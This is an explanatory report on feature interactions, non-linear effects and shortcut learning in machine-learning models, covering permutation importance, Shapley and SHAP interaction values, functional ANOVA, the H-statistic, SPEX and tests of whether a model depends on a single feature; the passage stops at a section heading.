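# Feature Interactions, Non-linear Effects and the Risk of Single-Feature Shortcuts in Machine-Learning Models

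## Background: how a model uses features

A sentiment classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a text, such as a film review, is positive or negative. Suppose one classifier outputs "positive" whenever the word "amazing" appears, while another also uses the words before it, so that it treats "amazing" as praise and "not amazing" as a complaint. The two give the same answer on most reviews, because most people who write "amazing" mean it. But the first classifier wrongly labels "the acting was not amazing" as positive.

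The first classifier bases its decision on one property of the text, while the second uses the joint effect of two properties, which statisticians call an interaction. This report examines the more general claim that a trained model should base its decisions on how several features combine, and that heavy dependence on a single feature is a defect. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defended a version of it for language in *Competency Problems*, which is also the source of the "amazing" example. A more practical version appears in work on tables of customer data. In *Residual analysis for model debugging*, Hall (2019) concluded that a model for predicting credit-card default depended too heavily on one input, the customer's most recent repayment status.

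In a companion notebook, Hall (2019) gave two reasons for concern when a model is highly sensitive to any one input. Input values drift once a model is in use, for instance in a recession, and if the output depends heavily on one input, drift in that input can shift the model's output as a whole. The model is also easier to game, because a person who wants a particular output has to manipulate only one input. Neither problem necessarily shows up in the usual measurements. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) argues for model debugging, the practice of finding and fixing faults in trained models, because standard assessments leave out much of what can go wrong after deployment. O'Reilly's *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models* similarly argues that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to fairness, privacy, security or stability.

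### Features, labels and data

A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model can use. It can be a column in a table of loan applicants, the presence of a word in a review, the background of a photograph, or a concept that a neural network encodes internally. The label is the correct answer for an input, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "default" or "no default" for a loan applicant.

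An algorithm sets the model's internal numbers using training data, which are inputs paired with their labels. Developers hold back some of the labelled examples as test data, to check how well the model performs on inputs not used in training. They usually split the examples at random, so both sets come from the same source by the same process. Such examples are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

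The data a model processes in use often differs from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. For example, a model may process scans from a new hospital, or reviews from a site where people are more sarcastic.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Testing a model on a randomly held-out part of the dataset shows whether it has memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on accidental correlations in the data source, because the test data contain the same correlations.

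Suppose every review contains exactly one adjective, "amazing" or "awful", sometimes preceded by a "not" that reverses its meaning. If no review in the collection contains "not", a classifier that uses only the adjective and one that uses both words will each score 100% on the test data, and more test reviews from the same source will never distinguish them. On a site where half the reviews contain "not", the adjective-only classifier drops to 50%, the same as random guessing, while the other stays at 100%.

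Collecting more data the same way does not remove its bias. Gardner and colleagues analyzed a simple model of biased data collection in which the people compiling a dataset tend to discard examples where a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. The resulting correlation between the word and the label settles at a fixed value as the dataset grows. A model that relies on this correlation can score well on i.i.d. test data but will fail on data without the bias.

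*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the experimenters controlled for location. At least three features could separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would use shape, but nothing in the training data favours it over the other two.

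That paper is where the term "shortcut learning" got its current definition. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass:

| Decision rule | Training data | i.i.d. test data | Systematically different data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes |

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, which reveals a mismatch between the solution the developer intended and the one the model learned. An ordinary test set catches overfitting, but catching a shortcut takes data on which the shortcut fails. For example, randomising the sizes of the stars and moons would expose a model that tells them apart by counting pixels. The definition also requires an intended solution, and the paper concedes that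 which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

Researchers had already studied parts of shortcut learning as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect before Geirhos and colleagues set out to bring these under one heading. Two of the cases they collected have become standard examples. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital and its pneumonia rate. They also pass on a story about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

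### Correlation with the label versus reliance by the model

A model's reliance on a feature is the degree to which its outputs change when someone changes that feature. A correlation between the feature and the label doesn't show that a particular trained model uses the feature, because the correlation is a property of the dataset and can be checked without a model.

Even before a model is trained, a feature's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether changing that feature would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a reply to Gardner and colleagues, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a collection like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" will usually leave the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. The paper also constructs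 the reverse case, a toy grammar in which negation appears in exactly half of all sentences and is equally common in positive and negative ones. In this grammar, neither the negation nor the adjective correlates with the label, but changing either one changes the label.

How strongly a feature predicts the label does not determine whether a model uses it. A model trained on the pizza reviews might use the word "pizza" or ignore it, and the correlations in the data would be the same. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made synthetic datasets with two features whose predictive strength they could set exactly. They then compared how much trained networks relied on each feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. In one setting, the first feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the second 85%. The networks relied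 too heavily on the second feature when it was much easier to extract from the input.

A model's accuracy also doesn't show which features it relies on. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on each feature among all the models that predict well. To learn what a particular model relies on, a developer has to probe that model, and developers mostly use two measures to do this.

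### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy from shuffling one column of the data. The developer scores the trained model on the test data. Then they shuffle the values of one feature among the rows, leave every other column alone, and score the model again without retraining it. The shuffled column still holds the same values, but they no longer carry any information about the label. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001.

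Take 100 reviews from the simplified world above. Half contain "amazing" and half "awful", and in each half five of the fifty reviews have a "not". The accuracies, averaged over many shuffles, come out like this:

| Classifier | Data intact | Adjective shuffled | Negation shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the adjective only | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Uses adjective and negation | 100% | 50% | 82% |

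For the adjective-only classifier, the adjective has an importance of 40 points and negation has none. For the other classifier, the adjective has an importance of 50 points and negation has 18. Shuffling negation leaves that classifier with 82% accuracy because a shuffled entry matches the original by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Negation has no correlation with the label in these 100 reviews, since half are positive both among those with "not" (five of ten) and among those without it (45 of 90). A developer who screened features by correlation would discard the column, though the better classifier needs it. Shuffling the column lowers accuracy by 18 points, more than the 10 points that separate the two classifiers on intact data. Shuffling does more damage than removing the feature because it also puts a false "not" into reviews that never had one.

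Fisher and colleagues express the same idea as a ratio, which they call model reliance. It is the model's expected loss (its average error) after scrambling divided by its expected loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The adjective-only classifier goes from 10% errors to 50%, so its reliance on the adjective is 5 and its reliance on negation is 1. The ratio is undefined for the other classifier because it makes no errors before scrambling. Values can also fall below 1, for example when a model treats a feature as a sign of a positive label but in the data it is a sign of a negative one.

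### Shapley values

Permutation importance gives each feature one number for a whole dataset, while Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are a rule for sharing a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned them into a general tool for explaining models, called SHAP.

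The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output over the data. It then reveals the features of one input one at a time and records how much each revelation moves the expected output. The order usually matters, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average movement over all possible orders. In symbols, with M features and v(S) for the expected output once the features in the set S are known, the value for feature i is

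φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways, so the sum is short. The classifier that uses both words outputs 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Its output for the review "not amazing" is 0, and its average output over the 100 reviews is 0.5.

| Order of revealing | Expected output at each step | Adjective's share | Negation's share |
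| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective first | 0.5 → 0.9 → 0 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Negation first | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.05 | −0.45 |

The shares add up to −0.5, the difference between the output and the base value, and nearly all of that comes from "not". For "amazing" without "not", the same classifier's shares are +0.45 for the adjective and +0.05 for the absence of a negation. For "not amazing", the adjective-only classifier's shares are +0.5 for the adjective and 0 for the negation, and its output is wrong.

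Lundberg and Lee argue for this way of dividing the credit on the ground that it is the only additive method in which the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and the shares are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's share does not fall. Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes eight million at 23, so software generally approximates them or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

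Averaging the sizes of the Shapley values over many inputs ranks the features for the whole dataset, but this ranking can differ from the one given by permutation importance. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show this in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They generated 20 random features and an unrelated random target, then trained a model made of decision trees on a small sample. The model overfitted, so its outputs depended on noise. Permutation importance on test data rated all 20 features as irrelevant, which is correct as a measure of what helps the model predict new cases. The SHAP ranking showed which features the model was using, which is more directly useful to a developer who suspects that a model relies on something it shouldn't.

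Both measures become less trustworthy when features are correlated. Shuffling the height column in a table of patients will produce some rows that describe a two-metre adult who weighs 40 kilograms. The training data contains no such patient, so the model's output for that row may have little to do with its output for real patients. Shapley values have the same weakness whenever the software fills in the unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones. Molnar and colleagues add that the distortion is worst in models that rely on interactions.

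## What non-linear effects and interactions are

Two features interact in a model when the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other. A model of how patients respond to two drugs contains an interaction if the first drug helps only the patients who also take the second. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea to agricultural experiments that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran at the Rothamsted station in the 1840s, which covered every combination of treatments. Varying one factor at a time doesn't show the effect of changing two together, and in 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only experiments covering every combination give information about interactions.

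### The four-point test

To test a model for an interaction, choose two values of one feature, a and a′, and two values of another, b and b′. Leave all the other features alone, run the model on the four combinations, and compute

f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

This is the effect of moving from a′ to a when the other feature is b, minus the effect of the same move when the other feature is b′. It is zero when the two effects are equal.

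The sentiment classifier that uses both words outputs 1 for "amazing", 0 for "not amazing", 0 for "awful" and 1 for "not awful". Its four-point difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the words interact. The classifier that uses only the adjective has a difference of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

A single non-zero result from the four-point test proves that the model contains an interaction. To rule one out, the result must be zero for every choice of values and every setting of the other features. In that case the model's output is a sum of two functions, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines interactions this way and extends the definition to three or more features. For numeric features it also gives a calculus version, in which two features interact if the average square of the mixed second derivative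 ∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ is above zero. Tsang and colleagues point out that this version does not apply to many neural networks, because they consist of flat pieces joined at the edges, and the second derivatives are zero on each piece. The four-point test still works on these networks, provided the four points do not all lie on one piece.

### Curved effects

An effect is non-linear if its size per unit changes along the feature's range. This can happen without any interaction. Friedman and Popescu built an artificial function that contains both:

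F(x) = 9 · exp(−3(1−x₁)²) · exp(−3(1−x₂)²) · exp(−3(1−x₃)²) − 0.8 · exp(−2(x₄−x₅)) + 2 · sin²(πx₆) − 2.5(x₇−x₈)

The effect of x₆ is strongly curved. Raising x₆ from 0 to 0.5 adds 2 to the output, and raising it further to 0.9 subtracts about 1.8. But these changes are the same for all values of the other features, so every four-point difference that involves x₆ is zero. The effects of x₇ and x₈ are linear. The first three features are multiplied together, which creates a three-way interaction, and x₄ and x₅ interact as a pair.

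Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 noisy examples from this function, added 92 irrelevant features, and fitted three kinds of model. On a scale where always guessing the median has an error of 1, a linear model had an error of 0.69, a model with curved main effects 0.61, and a model with interactions 0.49. Much of that error came from noise that no model could predict. Measured against the noise-free function, the errors were 0.58, 0.43 and 0.18. So an additive model that allows curves can still have a large error, at least when the true function has strong interactions.

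Two features can also interact when the effect of each is linear. For example, a worker's pay is the hourly wage times the hours worked. At a fixed wage, pay rises in a straight line with hours, but the slope of that line is the wage, so an extra hour adds more pay when the wage is higher.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance") splits a whole model into main effects and interactions:

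F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the model's average output. Each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, each fᵢⱼ is the interaction of two features (their joint effect beyond their main effects), and the later terms cover triples and larger groups. With d features there are 2ᵈ terms. An additive model has only the constant and the main effects.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give the recipe for the terms. For any set of features S, average the model's output over all the other features, then subtract every term that belongs to a smaller set inside S:

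f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all T strictly inside S

The main effect of a single feature is the average output at that feature's value minus the overall average. The interaction term for a pair is what remains of the average output at the pair's values after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. If the features are statistically independent, the decomposition is unique and the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. In a model with two independent features, the interaction term at (a, b) is also the four-point difference averaged over all reference values a′ and b′.

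### AND and XOR

Suppose two features, A and B, are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. AND outputs 1 only if both are 1, and XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one is.

| A | B | AND | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four-point difference is 1 for AND and −2 for XOR, so both are interactions. Their decompositions differ a lot:

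| Term | AND | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Main effect of A (at 0, at 1) | −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0 |
| Main effect of B (at 0, at 1) | −0.25, +0.25 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction if A = B | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Interaction if A ≠ B | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | one third | all |

In AND, each feature is informative by itself. Learning that A is 1 raises the chance of a positive label from 25% to 50%, and learning that A is 0 lowers it to zero. In XOR, learning either feature alone leaves the chance at 50%, but the two together determine the label.

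The share of a model's output variance that comes from interactions also depends on the data. The sentiment classifier that uses both words computes an XOR. On a site where half the reviews contain "not", all of the variance in its output comes from the interaction. In the earlier collection, where only 10% of reviews contained "not", 64% comes from the main effect of the adjective and 36% from the interaction. The four-point difference is 2 in both cases because it depends only on the model.

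A feature can have no main effect and still affect the output for every input. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) uses the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, in which X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising X₁ by one unit adds 3 to the output for the half of inputs where X₂ is +1 and subtracts 3 for the other half, so the main effect of X₁ is zero. If the developer splits the data by X₂, the effect of X₁ is linear in each half.

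### The output scale

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and then convert it to a probability. Two features can interact on one of these scales but not on the other.

Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −3 and adds 2 for each of two risk factors that a person has.

| Risk factors | Log-odds | Probability |
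| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |
| Only the first | −1 | 0.269 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | +1 | 0.731 |

In log-odds, the four-point difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the model is additive on that scale. In probabilities, it is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24. Either factor raises the probability by 22 percentage points when the other is absent and by 46 when the other is present.

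Medical statisticians also compare risks by their ratios, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for all three scales. On the ratio scale, there is no interaction if p₁₁ × p₀₀ / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) equals 1, where p₁₁ is the risk with both factors and p₀₀ the risk with neither. Here the result is 0.48. The same four predictions thus show a positive interaction in probabilities, none in log-odds, and a negative one in ratios. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) reviews the arguments for using additive or multiplicative scales.

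In a crossover interaction, the effect of one feature changes direction depending on the other. In XOR, for example, raising A raises the output when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, citing earlier work by Loftus, explains that transforming the outcome can remove or create an interaction as long as it is not a crossover. A change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order can't remove a crossover because it can't turn a fall into a rise.

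A model's decision is usually a score compared with a threshold. For binary inputs A and B, an additive score can produce AND by answering "yes" when A + B exceeds 1.5. No additive score can produce XOR, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to score above the threshold, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) at or below it, but in an additive model the first two scores have the same total as the last two. A requirement that a model's decisions "use interactions" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale. Any logistic regression with two active features and no product terms meets it in probabilities but not in log-odds.

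### Suppressor variables

A model can also need two features jointly without any interaction between them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example. One sensor records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the noise, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, x₁ − x₂ = s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It is statistically independent of the signal, but it lets the model cancel the noise in x₁.

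Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, where the noise is independent of the signal and has three times its standard deviation. Then x₁ alone explains 10% of the signal's variance, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. But the model x₁ − x₂ is a sum of two linear main effects, so its four-point difference is always zero. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a practical case in which a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise.

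In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many popular explanation methods on a simple two-feature problem and found that most of them assign non-zero importance to the suppressor when the noise is correlated. Gjølbye and colleagues regard this as a false positive, because a doctor might conclude that the unaffected brain region is related to epilepsy. Their method, PatternLocal, removes the false attribution. However, the attribution correctly describes what the model relies on, because changing x₂ by one unit changes the model's output by one unit. A developer who wants to know what could break the model needs to know that it relies on the noise probe, since the model would fail if the probe did.

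Suppressors can also interact with other features. In another example from the same paper, the label depends on the sign of s₁ × s₂, but the model receives only x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which expands to x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃². It contains an interaction between every pair of features and a quadratic effect of the suppressor, x₃.

### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

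Partial dependence is the average output of a model when one feature, or a small set of features, is set to a chosen value for every row of the data. For a set S, the estimate from N rows is

F_S(x_S) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(x_S, xᵢ,₋S)

where xᵢ,₋S stands for the i-th row's own values of all the other features. To get the partial dependence on age at 40, a developer sets everyone's age to 40, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve.

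A feature's average effect curve can hide interactions. In XOR, the average curve for each feature is flat at 0.5. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, show a less extreme case in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day has different effects on working days and other days, and the average curve blends the two patterns. Drawing a separate curve for each row of data reveals the interaction, because the curves would all have the same shape if the feature had no interactions.

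Friedman and Popescu turned partial dependence into a measure of how strongly two features interact, the H-statistic. Shift each partial dependence function so that its average is zero. If features j and k do not interact, their joint function is the sum of their separate ones, and H² measures how far it departs from that sum:

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

H² is 0 for an additive pair, one third for AND, and 1 for XOR. For the sentiment classifier it is 0.36 when 10% of reviews contain "not". A related version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others combined, so a developer can first find the features that have interactions and then look for which features they interact with.

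The denominator covers only the joint effect of the two features, so a pair that barely affects the output can still have a high H². This probably explains why, in a test on artificial data in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the statistic failed to detect the true interaction between x₁ and x₂ and was highest for two pairs of features that had no effect on the target. Friedman and Popescu had anticipated this problem and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model when only influential interactions matter. They also proposed measuring how large H becomes by chance, by generating artificial labels from an additive model, which has no interactions, and retraining on them. With this correction, they found the interactions among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and between x₄ and x₅ in their own experiment, and found none for x₆ to x₁₀.

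Even so, there is no agreed value of H at which an interaction counts as strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1 and can be unstable when software computes it on a random subsample to save time. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, also found that H responds to changes in the main effects, which makes it hard to compare pairs of features.

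### SHAP interaction values

The H-statistic describes a whole dataset. SHAP interaction values do the same job for a single prediction, by extending Shapley values to pairs. For features j and l, among p features in total, the formula is

Φⱼₗ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (2(p − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {j, l}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {l}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither j nor l, and v(S) is the expected output once the features in S are known. The second bracket is the four-point difference again, with "known" and "unknown" as the two values of each feature. The factor of 2 divides the interaction equally between the pair.

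For the review "not amazing", the ordinary Shapley values were −0.05 for "amazing" and −0.45 for "not". With only two features, S can only be the empty set, and the bracket is 0 − 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.9. Half of this, −0.45, is assigned to each word. Subtracting that from the Shapley values leaves +0.40 for "amazing" and 0 for "not". So "amazing" raises the output on its own, "not" has no effect on its own, and their interaction lowers the output by 0.9. The Shapley value of −0.05 made "amazing" look nearly irrelevant because its own effect of +0.40 and its −0.45 share of the interaction nearly cancelled out.

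### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the data may not determine whether an effect is an interaction. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₁² and x₁x₂ are equal in every row, though x₁² is a curved main effect and x₁x₂ is an interaction. Similarly, if two binary features A and B always agree, then A alone, B alone and A AND B all fit the data equally well, because no row has different values for A and B. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. To counter this in models made of decision trees, they propose favoring splits on features already used in the same branch.

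Another ambiguity remains even if the model's formula is known exactly, because the functional ANOVA can average over the other features in more than one way. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution, and have a correlation of 0.5. If the software draws values of x₂ without regard to x₁, the main effects are x₁ and x₂ and the interaction is zero. If it draws x₂ from its distribution given x₁, a high x₁ tends to come with a high x₂, and the main effects become 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂. Since the terms must still add up to F, the decomposition now has an "interaction" of −0.5(x₁ + x₂), even though the model is purely additive. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general formula for this distortion.

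Ignoring the correlation avoids the false interaction but means running the model on implausible inputs. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues note that partial dependence and the H-statistic both have this weakness. They also point to Hooker's 2007 generalised decomposition, which adds conditions that make the terms unique when features are dependent. For a developer, the safest evidence is a four-point test on inputs that could all occur.

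### Finding interactions in language models

A film review can have hundreds of words, and any group of them might interact. Among 100 words there are over 75 million groups of five. Until recently, methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised that limit to about 1,000.

SPEX treats each word as a switch. It hides some of the words, runs the model on what remains, and records one number, such as the score for "positive". Then it writes this number as a sum with one term for each possible group of words:

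f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m lists which words are visible, k stands for a group of words, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the visible words in the group. Each term's sign depends on whether that count is odd or even, so the term for a pair is an XOR. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition of the model's response to hiding words, if each word is equally likely to be visible or hidden.

The method depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all coefficients F(k) are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement is a sum of many coefficients, usually with at most one large one. It then repeats the measurements with shifted masks, which flip the sign of the large coefficient in a pattern that identifies its group of words. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used to recover messages from a noisy channel.

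On long inputs, the sums SPEX produced predicted the model's output under new random masks up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while SPEX identified the double negative. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, SPEX picked out the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

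Kang and colleagues also used SPEX for debugging. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is rolling away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. This suggests that the model was responding to the original puzzle rather than the modified one, though one example can't establish that.

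SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one input of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses another regularity, which is that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups made by dropping one word usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

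The same method works on a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads (the components that move information between words) in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep than when they used a method that scored each head separately.

SPEX can fail if a model's interactions are not sparse, and ProxySPEX does worse when large groups of features matter but their subgroups do not. XOR is the simplest example of the second problem, since a decision tree gains nothing from its first split on either feature.

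*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, supports the assumption of sparsity. It found that only a small fraction of the interactions in language models were large. But it is less clear that finding them is always worth the computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic problems, using a method that ignores interactions. The method did about as well with 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. The original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations, so this comparison did not test ProxySPEX at full strength.

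## What it means to depend on one feature

A model without interactions does not necessarily depend on one feature. An additive model can sum the effects of fifty columns and need all of them. To show that a model depends on a single feature, a developer has to establish that the model needs the feature and that it needs little else. Shuffling can test both:

- **Necessity:** shuffle the feature and leave everything else alone. If performance collapses, the feature is necessary.
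- **Sufficiency:** shuffle everything else and leave the feature alone. If performance survives, the feature is sufficient.

A model depends on a single feature when that feature is both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance, or nearly so. Permutation importance tests necessity by shuffling the feature's values and measuring how much performance drops. The sufficiency test shuffles every other feature and measures how much performance remains.

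### Four toy models

As before, A and B are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first three models below use A alone, A XOR B, and A AND B. The fourth averages five sensors that always report the same 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.5. A is one of these sensors. Every model is right on all intact inputs.

| Model | A shuffled | All except A shuffled | Everything shuffled | A necessary? | A sufficient? |
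| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 50% | 100% | 50% | yes | yes |
| A XOR B | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes | no |
| A AND B | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | partly | partly |
| Average of five sensors | 100% | 50% | 50% | no | no |

In XOR, every feature is necessary and none is sufficient, because neither is informative without the other.

For AND, accuracy is 75% when only B is shuffled, the same as for a model that always predicts "no". A fairer baseline is the 62.5% accuracy when both columns are shuffled. Compared with that, keeping A intact recovers 12.5 of the 37.5 points lost.

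No single sensor is necessary or sufficient, because the other four outvote it whether they are right or wrong. Any three sensors together are both necessary and sufficient. An irrelevant feature gets the same scores as a single sensor. For example, B scores 100% and 50% in the model that uses only A. Testing one feature at a time therefore can't distinguish a redundant signal from a useless one.

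Both tests give the model a hybrid input, with the feature from one row and everything else from another. They differ only in which row supplies the correct label. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the two rows have different labels half the time, and the output can then match only one of them. So if accuracy stays at 100% in the sufficiency test, it is at most 50% in the necessity test, which makes sufficiency the stricter requirement.

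Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, write both tests as differences in expected loss, for a single feature or a group G:

necessity = E[L(f(X̃_G, X₋G), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)]

sufficiency = E[L(f(X̃), Y)] − E[L(f(X_G, X̃₋G), Y)]

The tilde marks shuffled values, and X₋G is all features outside the group. The sufficiency formula uses fully shuffled data as its baseline, which excludes what the model would score by chance. With the error rate as the loss, A has a necessity of 25 percentage points and a sufficiency of 12.5 in the AND model.

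### Randomized AUC

A stricter version comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, who used it to show that networks can ignore all but the simplest feature in their data. Let S be a set of features and Sᶜ all the others. To create S-randomized data, take an input x with its label y, draw a second input x̄ independently, and copy its values of S into the first:

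((x̄^S, x^Sᶜ), y)

The S-randomized accuracy is the model's accuracy on such data, and the S-randomized AUC is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it correctly predicts. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for a positive prediction changes. The area is 1 if every positive scores higher than every negative. For a random score, it equals the share of positives in the data, which is 0.5 when the classes are balanced.

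A model relies exclusively on S if it behaves like this:

| | Accuracy | AUC | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S randomized | 0.5 | 0.5 | randomly shuffled between positives and negatives |
| Sᶜ randomized | unchanged | unchanged | essentially identical |

The definition draws all of S from the same second input, which preserves the relationships within S. With the five sensors, accuracy is 50% if a developer keeps one sensor and shuffles the other four as a block, but 69% if they shuffle the four columns separately, because the false readings then partly cancel out.

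*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) also adapts the sufficiency test to language models. It keeps one feature of an input, removes or masks the others, and counts how often the model repeats its original answer. Because the test compares the model's new answers with its original one, it works even when nobody knows the right answer. The paper then checks whether the three features that a model cited as its reasons scored highest.

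### Correlated columns can hide dependence

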